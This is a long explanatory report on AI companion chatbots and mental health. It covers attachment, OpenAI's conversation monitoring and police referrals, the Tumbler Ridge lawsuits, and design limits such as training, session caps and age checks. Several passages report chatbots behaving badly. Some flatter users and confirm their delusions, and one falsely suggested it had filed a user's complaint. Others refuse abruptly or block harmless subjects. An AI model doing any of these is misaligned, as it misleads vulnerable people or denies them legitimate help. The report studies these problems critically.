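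A duty to protect dependent users cannot require a company to keep every model forever. Keeping a model as sycophantic as GPT-4o could have harmed some of the users attached to it. A company can at least give notice, let people save their conversations, and avoid encouraging a bond it expects to break. It could also tell new users that their companion may change.

### Attachment as something people choose

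Defenders of companion chatbots object that these concerns treat affection as a sign that something is wrong. People love pets and fictional characters, and nobody calls a novelist exploitative because readers are sad when a series ends. An adult with few friends may know that a chatbot is software and still find the evenings easier with it.

Some research suggests that AI companions can help people. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found short-term benefits, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme with nearly 1,000 older adults that reported a decline in loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) points out that effects vary with age, patterns of use and how people form attachments, so an average may hide benefits to some users. Companions may also be less habit-forming than critics suppose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment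 and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

The benefit looks smaller when the alternative is another person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 new university students. For two weeks they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Defenders can fairly reply that a housebound man of 80 does not have a new student's easy access to other people.

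They can also argue that trials assign chatbots to people who did not ask for them, and that people who seek out a companion might benefit more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who had chosen to use Character.AI for about a year. It found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have kept their companions longer.

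Returning to a product after a break, knowing what it does and being free to stay away, is one sign of a real choice. Zhao and colleagues' participants said they used AI less than the comparison group did, even two weeks after their two-week break from it ended. This is weak evidence that habit had been driving their use, because the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. Researchers could repeat the experiment with companion apps and tell users plainly how the company makes money before they decide whether to return.

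Most users could return gladly and still be exploited, just as the hiker is glad of the water. Some philosophers defend the seller by pointing to the hiker's gratitude. They doubt that an offer that saves the hiker's life can be worse than no offer, if the seller had every right to walk past. This argument is less persuasive for a company that deliberately strengthened the attachment it profits from. But it is a good reason to regulate the terms before banning the product, because a ban on selling water in the desert would leave the hiker to die. A rule against making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, or against charging attached users more, would let the widower keep his companion.

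## Does monitoring conversations for danger protect users?

Fair prices and honest farewells do little for someone who opens a chatbot during a suicidal crisis. Companies try to find such users by scanning everyone's conversations for signs of danger. Supporters of open access and defenders of mental privacy disagree about this practice.

### From a flag to a phone call

Escalation means passing a conversation from the automated system to a human reviewer, a contact, a crisis service or the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works when a user may be planning violence:

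1. Software scans what users write and do. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, and language models that reason about what a message means.
2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation and look at the account's behaviour over time, since the software may misjudge what the user intended.
3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, close the account, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria.
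4. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

When the danger is to the user, ChatGPT usually starts by suggesting a crisis line in its reply, which doesn't require an employee to read the conversation. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line early in a long conversation but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

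### Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering adults Trusted Contact, a feature that falls between a crisis line and an emergency service. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, such as his sister, who then receives an invitation describing the role. The feature starts only if she accepts within a week, and either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

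If he later writes about ending his life and the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells him that OpenAI may notify his sister and suggests ways to start a conversation with her himself. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends his sister a short message by email, by text or in the app. In it, OpenAI tells her that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks her to check on him and links to advice on how to do it. OpenAI does not send her his words or a transcript.

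This is much better consent than a clause in the terms of service. The user agrees to something he might refuse in a crisis while he is still calm, much as some psychiatric patients write instructions for their care during a future episode. But he can remove his sister when the crisis comes, and the warning gives him time to do so. OpenAI accepts that risk to avoid acting without his knowledge.

Withholding the transcript from the person alerted protects whatever the user wrote about his marriage or about her. But she then has to guess how urgent the matter is, because the same short message could follow a passing dark remark or a plan for that night. She may also be asleep or part of what is upsetting him.

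People with nobody to nominate get no help from the feature, and they include some of the loneliest users. It also covers only self-harm. Someone may be in great danger without mentioning self-harm, like the person in OpenAI's 2025 post who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible enough to drive around the clock. At launch, OpenAI had no results from the feature to report and relied on research suggesting that contact with other people protects against suicide.

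Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Harm tested these alerts by posing as children in crisis, and in almost all cases no alert reached the parent. The group's research supports Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is not a neutral tester. But it is easier to judge whether an alert arrived than whether a reply was harmful, so this finding deserves more weight than the group's overall failure rate.

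### Most alarms are false

Most people on the insurer's hypothetical list of people with psychosis did not have it, and even a much more accurate detector of suicidal danger would mostly flag people who are not in danger. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are in danger, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15%. Suppose also that the detector flags 95% of the people in danger (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

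People in danger whom it flags: 1,500 × 0.95 = 1,425

Other people whom it flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Share of flagged people who are in danger: 1,425 / 11,410 = 12.5%

Seven out of eight flags are therefore wrong. If human reviewers recognise 80% of the real cases and dismiss 90% of the false ones, more than half of the remaining flags are right, but the reviewers also dismiss the flags for 285 people who needed help. The company could instead set the software to flag only the clearest cases. The last row of the table shows the result if this cuts sensitivity to 50% and raises specificity to 99.99%.

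| Method | People in danger flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right | People in danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% | 75 |
| Software, then reviewers | 1,140 | about 1,000 | 53% | 360 |
| Stricter software alone | 750 | about 100 | 88% | 750 |

Only the 0.15% figure comes from real data, and most of the people it includes will not attempt suicide that week. If "in danger" meant attempting suicide within days, far fewer than 1,500 people would be in danger, and a larger share of the flags would be false.

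Review also intrudes on users' privacy. To bring the false alarms down from 9,985 to about 1,000, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of all 11,410 flagged people. At ten minutes a case, a service with 800 million weekly users would need about 38,000 full-time reviewers, far more than OpenAI has. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up, and a former reviewer who felt that she read people's diaries for a living. In practice, a company has to either use software that flags fewer people, and so miss more who are in danger, or let some flags wait.

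Whether 12.5% is good enough depends on what the company does with the flag. Showing a crisis line to eight people so that one sees it when they need it does little harm to the other seven. Alerting relatives of all eight is harder to justify, and sending police to all eight homes would be reckless. A company can therefore set a low threshold for showing a crisis line and a much higher one for involving other people.

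Violence is a harder case because it is much rarer. If one user in a million were planning an attack, the original detector would flag about 10,000 harmless people for every attacker. Many of them would be writing a thriller or venting about an employer. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one. Barez thinks a credible threat shows up only in patterns across many sessions. If he is right, better detection would require companies to keep longer records of every user's conversations.

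### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI has confirmed the main steps. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that software detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then considered whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. It found a second account only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, no longer requiring a user to mention a target, a method and a time, and would refer the same account today. Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted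 the police.

What happened inside the company is less certain, and no court has made findings about it. The Next Web (2026) recounts reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. According to that reporting, some saw an imminent risk and urged the company to tell the Canadian police, but its leaders decided against it.

*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in a California federal court in April 2026, and that survivors and others filed thirty more in September, alleging that OpenAI knew of a planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. British Columbia and the local school board then sued to recover public costs, such as policing and a replacement school. Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) counts this as the 38th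 case and stresses that every claim is untested. The plaintiffs also blame ChatGPT's replies and design. OpenAI answers that they quote the conversations selectively, and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in the Raine case, these totals don't show what the other replies contained.

The chat logs could help settle some of this, but OpenAI asked the court to keep them sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law that limits the disclosure of electronic communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them entirely. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI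 had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons. If other courts agree about that law, users' conversations may have less legal protection than many people assume.

A fair judgment of the decision depends on more than the June 2025 flag, which looks like an obvious warning in hindsight. It also depends on how many other users OpenAI banned for similar conversations that year and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. Telling the police about all of them seems a small burden if there were ten such users, but if there were 50,000, officers would have had little chance of picking out the right one. The police also might not have found grounds to act eight months before the attack.

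The ban did little good by itself, since the shooter opened another account. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim in court papers that, after a run of safer replies in late 2025, the shooter complained about the new version and wrote of switching to another AI tool. According to OpenAI, the shooter's use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. OpenAI makes these claims in its own defence, but if they are true, stricter safeguards may have sent a dangerous user to a tool it could not monitor.

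### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI now contacts the police more often than many users probably realise. The company disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, and it claims that these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). With 800 million weekly users, 200 referrals would be about one for every four million users.

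The number of referrals is little help in judging whether they work. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria have doubled the number or barely changed it. It also didn't say which countries were involved, how many referrals concerned threats to a particular person, or how many led to an arrest or turned out to be mistakes. Most of the two hundred referrals could have concerned harmless people, and the software could also have missed thousands of dangerous ones.

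OpenAI supported its claim by linking to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his young son and attack officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was answering its questions.

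OpenAI publishes better figures on government requests for user data than on its own referrals. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* records that in the second half of 2025 it received 75 government requests for the content of users' data and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts content requests at 146 in the first half of 2026. The company could give the same kind of breakdown for referrals. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to any particular statistics.

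### A therapist's duty and a company's

British Columbia's first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, nobody warned the woman, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

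OpenAI denies having the same duty. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company distinguishes itself from a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third party, but *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. Bryan Choi, a law professor whom Kitson cites, thinks a chatbot has no such relationship with its user under current law. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, adds that AI companies lack therapists' training in assessing threats.

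A therapist, who may see thirty patients a week, also knows their names and can ask them about anything worrying. A reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger who may be joking, may be 14 and may live under any of many legal systems.

A company differs from a stranger who overhears a threat, because it built the system that answered the user and chose to look for threats and decide which ones to report to the police. British Columbia claims, among other things, that OpenAI publicly took on this task and then performed it carelessly. That claim seems to fit better than *Tarasoff* because it depends less on treating a software company as a therapist. But it would let a company avoid liability by neither promising to look for threats nor looking for them.

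A broad duty to warn would create the opposite problem: companies would report far too many people, because they could be sued for failing to report a threat but not for reporting someone harmless. A court or legislature that imposed such a duty would therefore also need to hold companies accountable for careless referrals. California's courts have not yet decided these questions, and OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida over a 2025 university shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

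### What people hide when somebody may be reading

The privacy objection is that monitoring may harm the people it is meant to protect. A new father might not write down his regret if a stranger could read it. He has even more reason to keep quiet if officers might come to the door, and he may not tell anyone else either.

Some evidence for this comes from settings other than chatbots. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) describes his own research on people who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media. Some of them posted less, expressed fewer emotions and chose more "appropriate" language. A 1997 experiment by Carol Ford and colleagues is closer to the question. They had 562 teenagers listen to a recorded visit to a doctor and imagine that they were the patient. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% were willing to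 come back, compared with 62% when the doctor explained that there were exceptions. The choice was hypothetical, but the experiment isolates the effect of telling patients that someone else might have to know.

In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that had adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times, and estimated that compulsory ones raised homicides by about 5%. His explanation is that dangerous patients say less, or that therapists avoid treating them. This is a single study, and homicide rates change for many reasons that are hard to separate from a change in the law, but it gives a reason not to assume that more reporting means less violence.

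Sending police to someone in distress can itself put that person in danger. *The Washington Post* found signs of mental illness in about one in five people fatally shot by police in the United States from 2015 to 2024. Most police visits to people in distress end without violence, and this figure does not show how often a referral from a chatbot company would lead to harm. Chinmayi Sharma warns that biases in training data could also cause monitoring software to flag members of minority groups more often.

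Defenders of monitoring can reply that much of this objection applies to police involvement, not to scanning itself. Trusted Contact is opt-in, sends no officers and shares no transcript. Therapists also break confidentiality in an emergency, and millions of people still see them. And people lose little by not confiding in a chatbot that would only have agreed that life was hopeless.

This is a good defence of Trusted Contact, but it does not cover the police referrals, which OpenAI makes without the user's consent. It would help if companies told users plainly whether anyone monitors their conversations and when the police might see them, a modest proposal that Kitson reports. Some people would then say less, but they would at least be choosing to do so.

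### Results that would settle the dispute

Monitoring protects suicidal users only if fewer of them come to harm. To test this, OpenAI could promote Trusted Contact to a randomly chosen half of the adults who agree to take part in a study, and leave the others to find it in their settings. It would compare how many flagged users in each half needed hospital treatment for self-harm. If 2% normally needed treatment within a month and the feature cut this to 1.5%, the study would need about 10,800 flagged users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one in five people who saw the promotion signed up, it would need about 300,000 in each half. ChatGPT has enough users for a study that large, though few hospitals could run one.

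A week after an alert, the company could also ask contacts whether they reached the person, what they found and whether the message made things better or worse. Their answers would show how many alerts were false, which no laboratory test can establish.

If researchers told a random half of users who can read their messages, they could also survey all users anonymously about what they had held back. If fewer users received hospital treatment and people confided as much as before, the privacy objection to Trusted Contact would be much weaker. If people confided less and just as many were hurt, the feature would have failed on both measures.

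Police referrals need to be assessed separately. An independent body with access to the records could follow each referral for a year and report whether officers found a real plan, whether a court convicted the person, and whether anyone was hurt during the police visit. It could also check how many people convicted of serious violence had accounts that a company had flagged but never reported. A high share of real plans, with few injuries and few missed attackers, would justify the referrals. If most of the people referred were harmless, OpenAI should raise its threshold for referral, even though that would make another missed warning more likely.

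## Which limits can be built into the system, and do they work?

Monitoring usually finds people in danger only after they have written something alarming. Built-in limits can take effect earlier by restricting what a chatbot writes, how long and with whom it talks, and what data the company keeps afterwards. Many of these limits apply to everyone, so they can also protect people whom monitoring would miss.

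### Training a chatbot not to agree

Companies limit a chatbot's replies mainly through training. For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Clinicians reviewed its approach, wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides. In one example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. In the new reply, ChatGPT tells him that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. It ends by inviting him to keep chatting, which may not help someone who has been awake all night.

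Training can also make refusals less blunt. OpenAI uses a method called safe completions, in which the model gives a partial or general answer when a full one could be dangerous. But training only makes good replies more likely. If the model has repeatedly agreed with a user earlier in a conversation, that can still lead it to agree again.

Routing passes a sensitive conversation to a model that the company considers safer. This helps when someone has chosen an older, more flattering model. It fails if the software doesn't detect the danger, and the new model may also receive all the earlier replies that encouraged the user.

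A quicker remedy is to change the operator's hidden instructions. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions on claude.ai, its own service, and planned to improve the training of later models. A company that builds a companion app on either model writes its own instructions, so its users would not automatically get this protection.

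### What OpenAI's October 2025 update achieved

OpenAI announced that 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of its standards after the update. It measured the change in three ways.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in poor replies in live use | Acceptable replies in automated tests | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 27% before, 92% after | 39% |
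| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 77% before, 91% after | 52% |
| Emotional dependence | About 80% | 50% before, 97% after | 42% |

The live estimates and automated tests compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, while the clinicians compared the October version with the older GPT-4o.

*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27% figure does not mean that ChatGPT had been failing nearly three-quarters of users with psychosis. Choosing cases this way makes the tests demanding, but it can also exaggerate progress. If a teacher sets a new exam using only the questions a student got wrong last time, the student will probably score higher even without studying, because some of the mistakes were bad luck.

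The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found smaller gains than OpenAI's other figures imply. OpenAI had earlier reported that the first version of GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Cutting the remaining poor replies by 65% would make the total reduction about 74%, but the clinicians found a reduction of only 39% for psychosis and mania. These figures come from different conversations, so they need not match. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, compared with 50% if they had answered at random. None of the three measures shows whether users became less ill.

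### Long conversations

OpenAI also estimated that its October 2025 models stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It reported a slight decline on its mental health test for a later model, GPT-5.1, in that model's system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests). These tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they measure whether the new model can break from the pattern of those replies.

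OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user responds to each reply and tries to provoke a bad one. On self-harm, 9.9% of replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in ChatGPT that August, broke OpenAI's policies, three times the 3.3% rate of the model it replaced. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a conversation of 20 replies would rise from about 49% to 88%. Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain one. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy after release.

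OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported significant gains in handling conversations about self-harm and violence where the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. Anthropic found in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled longer conversations about as well as its predecessor, although its replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm.

Independent tests show large differences in safety between companies' chatbots. In research described by 404 Media, Grok and Gemini responded least safely to a user who showed signs of delusion, while Claude and the newest GPT model tested responded most safely. The safer models became more cautious as conversations went on, whereas the older models audited by Weilnhammer and colleagues became less cautious on average. Deterioration in long conversations is therefore not inevitable. The best safeguards now seem to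 keep working in many long conversations, but an update can weaken them, and some widely used chatbots have weaker safeguards.

Outsiders would therefore have to repeat their tests after each major update. Bentley, Alexander and colleagues (2025), most of them at the mental health company Spring Health, designed an automated test called VERA-MH that could make this affordable. Like the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, it relies on simulated users and an automated judge, but it focuses on suicide risk and uses criteria written by clinicians.

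### Breaks, time limits and age checks

Companies can also limit how long people talk to a chatbot. ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, but users can ignore the message, whereas a session cap ends the conversation. In October 2025 Character.AI announced a two-hour daily limit on open-ended chat for under-18s, and the following month it banned them from open-ended chat.

A cap on use might have helped the woman whose delusions began during two nearly sleepless nights with a chatbot, though she could have switched to another one. Experience with video games suggests that caps are hard to enforce. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. But their data covered players of all ages, so a fall among children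 alone might not have been visible.

Some chatbots also remind users that they are talking to software. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* cites research suggesting that these reminders do not reliably remove a chatbot's emotional influence on someone in distress. Weizenbaum's secretary was drawn in by ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* proposes adding friction, such as slower replies and questions that prompt reflection, and judging the result partly by whether users spend more time with other people.

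Age checks determine which users get stricter limits. OpenAI, for example, trains its model to refuse romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18, and not to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. But predictions can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are under 18, and its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would treat 1 million minors as adults and 4.5 million adults as minors, so a third of the people under the stricter rules would be adults.

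An adult wrongly identified as a teenager could correct the mistake with an identity document or a photograph of their face. That would link a legal identity to an account full of intimate conversations, a serious drawback for someone who chose a chatbot to stay anonymous. Correctly identified teenagers are not fully protected either. In OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations about eating disorders, about one in five of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies fell short of the company's standards for teenagers.

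### Keeping less of what people write

The simplest limit on data is to delete it soon. ChatGPT's temporary chats stay out of the user's history and saved memory, and OpenAI normally deletes them within 30 days. But a court can order a company to preserve conversations, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025, and deleting a conversation doesn't undo any sharing or training that has already happened.

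Running the model on the user's own phone or computer avoids much of this risk because the messages need not leave the device. However, models small enough to run on a phone are less capable and may miss signs of danger that a larger model would detect. A controlling partner who can unlock the phone may also be able to read all the messages.

An operator can keep intimate conversations separate from ordinary saved memory. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* describes a chatbot that sorts the details it remembers into sensitive ones, such as health and family, and non-sensitive ones, such as hobbies. An operator could delete the sensitive details sooner or keep them out of unrelated chats. But the sorting will sometimes fail. For example, the system might file a note that a student has stopped playing football under hobbies, when it could be an early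 sign of depression.

All these measures make it harder to protect people whose danger appears slowly. A chatbot that keeps no record of past conversations cannot detect that a man has felt hopeless every Sunday for six weeks. OpenAI has developed a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. This could help the man, but it requires OpenAI to keep information about the times he felt hopeless.

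An operator could compromise between privacy and safety by storing only a dated note that a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, showing him the note, and deleting it after a month. The note would reveal much less than a transcript, but it would still contain what an insurer might want to know, and it would be gone if his next crisis came more than a month later. A short, visible record seems better than keeping everything, but it does not remove the conflict.

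### Keeping the user as the author

Some designers want to limit how far a system interprets the user's life. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reflective agency as the capacity to interpret one's own experiences and find meaning in them autonomously. The paper draws on Aristotle's view that a voluntary act must begin in the person who performs it, with knowledge of the circumstances. If an app tells a woman what her diary entry means before she has thought about it, the app has done part of the reflection for her.

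They propose five principles:

1. **Internal origination:** the user starts the reflection and supplies the insight.
2. **Calibrated responsiveness:** the system helps more when the user is struggling and steps back when they are not.
3. **Reflective ambiguity:** the system leaves room for several interpretations.
4. **Transparency of mediation:** the user can see how the system reached a suggestion.
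5. **Self-continuity and ethical flourishing:** the system helps the user connect reflections over time with their own values.

If the woman writes that she snapped at her mother, an app following these principles might ask what the moment reminded her of. Mindsera, one of six apps that Kim and colleagues compared, automatically produces summaries such as "25% stress and 75% frustration". Day One leaves the interpretation to the writer, but some people find it harder to start without help.

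Kim and colleagues also surveyed 20 users of such apps. Sixteen preferred to start most or all of their reflections themselves, and 13 doubted that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. All 20 found it helpful when AI expanded on an entry, for instance with prompts, and 15 found summaries and tags helpful. Participants wanted more structured support when they were sad or anxious. The researchers call the survey exploratory and acknowledge that what people prefer may not be what helps them in the long run.

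The principles work better when a user describes a quarrel with his mother than when he describes a delusion. If he believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts, leaving the meaning open would be dangerous. *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* describes a similar proposal, "Affective Sovereignty", which would apply a measurable penalty when a system overrides a person's interpretation of their own emotions. A chatbot that told an elated man he might be ill could score badly, even if it was right.

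### Inviting users to question the reply

Other researchers want the interface to encourage doubt about what the model writes. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that distressed people are more likely to treat a reply as an instruction, especially if it seems to come from an authority. They propose "reflective interpretability", which borrows four practices from mental health care.

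In role induction, a therapist explains at the start what therapy can and cannot offer. A chatbot could do this when a user who normally asks about spreadsheets starts writing about his marriage. It would explain how it produces answers and which subjects it cannot help with, then ask what kind of support he wants.

Some psychiatric patients write advance directives, and a chatbot user could write something similar, describing their own warning signs and naming people they want the chatbot to encourage them to call. Unlike Trusted Contact, this would not require the company to alert anyone.

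A chatbot could ask users which approaches help and adjust gradually, much as a doctor titrates a drug's dose according to how the patient feels. It could also show how its answer would differ under another school of therapy. Seeing two reasonable answers to the same message might make users less likely to mistake either for the truth.

Finally, users need recourse when something goes wrong. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who believed ChatGPT had misled him into delusions and tried to report it. ChatGPT falsely suggested that it had filed a report for him, and OpenAI's support team sent standard answers. The researchers want staff to investigate such complaints and explain what happened.

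These are design ideas, and Pendse and colleagues call for more research on how people respond to them. Extra explanation could backfire by making a reply look more authoritative. Pendse and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI tested whether people understood the explanations. Extra steps could also drive away users who came to a chatbot because it was easy.

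### Safety levels and Ben-Zion's four safeguards

In *Making AI Safe for Mental Health Use*, Grant H. Brenner suggests matching the limits to what a system does. He adapts Anthropic's safety levels for catastrophic risks into six "AI Safety Levels for Mental Health", which he calls a preliminary model.

| Level | Type of system | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General-purpose AI with no mental health function | Basic AI ethics guidelines |
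| 2 | Apps that provide information | Expert review, disclaimers and no personal advice |
| 3 | Apps for supportive conversation and mood tracking | Human oversight, and no use in settings for severely ill people |
| 4 | Tools that assist clinical decisions | Clinical validation and use only by licensed professionals |
| 5 | Systems that give personalised therapeutic guidance | Compulsory human oversight and shared care |
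| 6 | Experimental systems with unknown capabilities | Research use only, under international oversight |

The levels have the same problem as licensing rules based on labels. ChatGPT might seem to belong at the first level, but many people use it for the guidance described at the fifth. A single conversation can also move through several levels in an hour. Whitmer (2026), in *What Evidence Should a Safety Claim Require?*, proposes a tiered standard for safety claims instead, which could avoid some of the difficulty of classifying products.

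Ziv Ben-Zion, a clinical neuroscientist, proposed rules for all emotionally responsive AI in *Nature* in 2025. A chatbot would regularly remind users that it is not human, and would pause and suggest professional help when a user's language showed severe distress. It would not simulate romance or discuss death, suicide or metaphysics. He also called for regular audits involving clinicians, ethicists and specialists in how people interact with AI.

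The audits would check whether the other rules worked, which matters because reminders alone seem weak. The ban on subjects is the most questionable rule. It might stop a delusional conversation early, but it would also keep a widow from talking about her husband's death.

### A man with a special mission

A man might spend three nights discussing philosophy with a chatbot, then tell it at three in the morning that it has revealed his mission to unite humanity and ask for help with his resignation letter.

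| Limit | What it might do | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The reply does not confirm the mission and advises him not to resign tonight | Earlier replies praising the mission may lead to more praise |
| Routing | A more cautious model answers | He may read the sudden change of tone as a test of his faith |
| Session cap | The conversation ends and he may go to sleep | He may continue with another chatbot |
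| Age check | If the service thinks he is under 18, stricter rules apply | He is an adult, so a correct check changes nothing |
| Memory turned off | The next conversation starts without the mission | He can explain it again, and the chatbot will not know about the sleepless nights |
| On-device processing | His employer and advertisers never see the conversation | Nobody else can notice that he is ill |
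| Reflective Agency | The chatbot asks what the mission means to him | The question may help him elaborate the delusion |
| Reflective interpretability | He sees how a differently worded question produces a different answer | He may decide that only the first answer was genuine |
| Ban on metaphysics | The chatbot would have ended the discussion on the first night | He may feel that someone is hiding the truth |

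Training probably matters most here, because he has asked a question and will act on the answer. A good reply might acknowledge how important the past few nights have felt to him, then say plainly that the chatbot is software and has no knowledge of any mission. It could decline to write the letter that night and ask whom he could call in the morning. If he had written about his lack of sleep, or the service had kept some record of the previous nights, it could also point out that he has hardly slept. A session cap would be more useful after such a reply than in place of it.

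### What limits can take away

Many users value a chatbot's patience most. In the interview study *It happened to be the perfect thing*, most participants found chatbots understanding and non-judgemental, a theme the researchers named "emotional sanctuary". Someone who finally writes down his worst thought and receives a standard warning may conclude that nobody can bear to hear it.

Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which users felt shocked and rejected when automated safeguards cut off a conversation, especially if they could not see why one subject was allowed and another was not. Some then looked for ways around the safeguards, which could leave them less protected. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) also cites research on distress caused by abrupt refusals.

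Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4.5 models suggest that a model can become safer without avoiding sensitive subjects altogether. The models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of clearly risky requests, and refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless ones, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. However, the tests used artificial requests, and the models are older ones.

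A limit can also make users lose a companion more gradually. De Freitas and Cohen (2025), in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps*, warn of "ambiguous loss", psychologists' term for grief without a clear ending, such as grief for a relative with dementia. If a company trains a companion to be less affectionate, the user may see the same name and picture in the app but feel that the character is gone.

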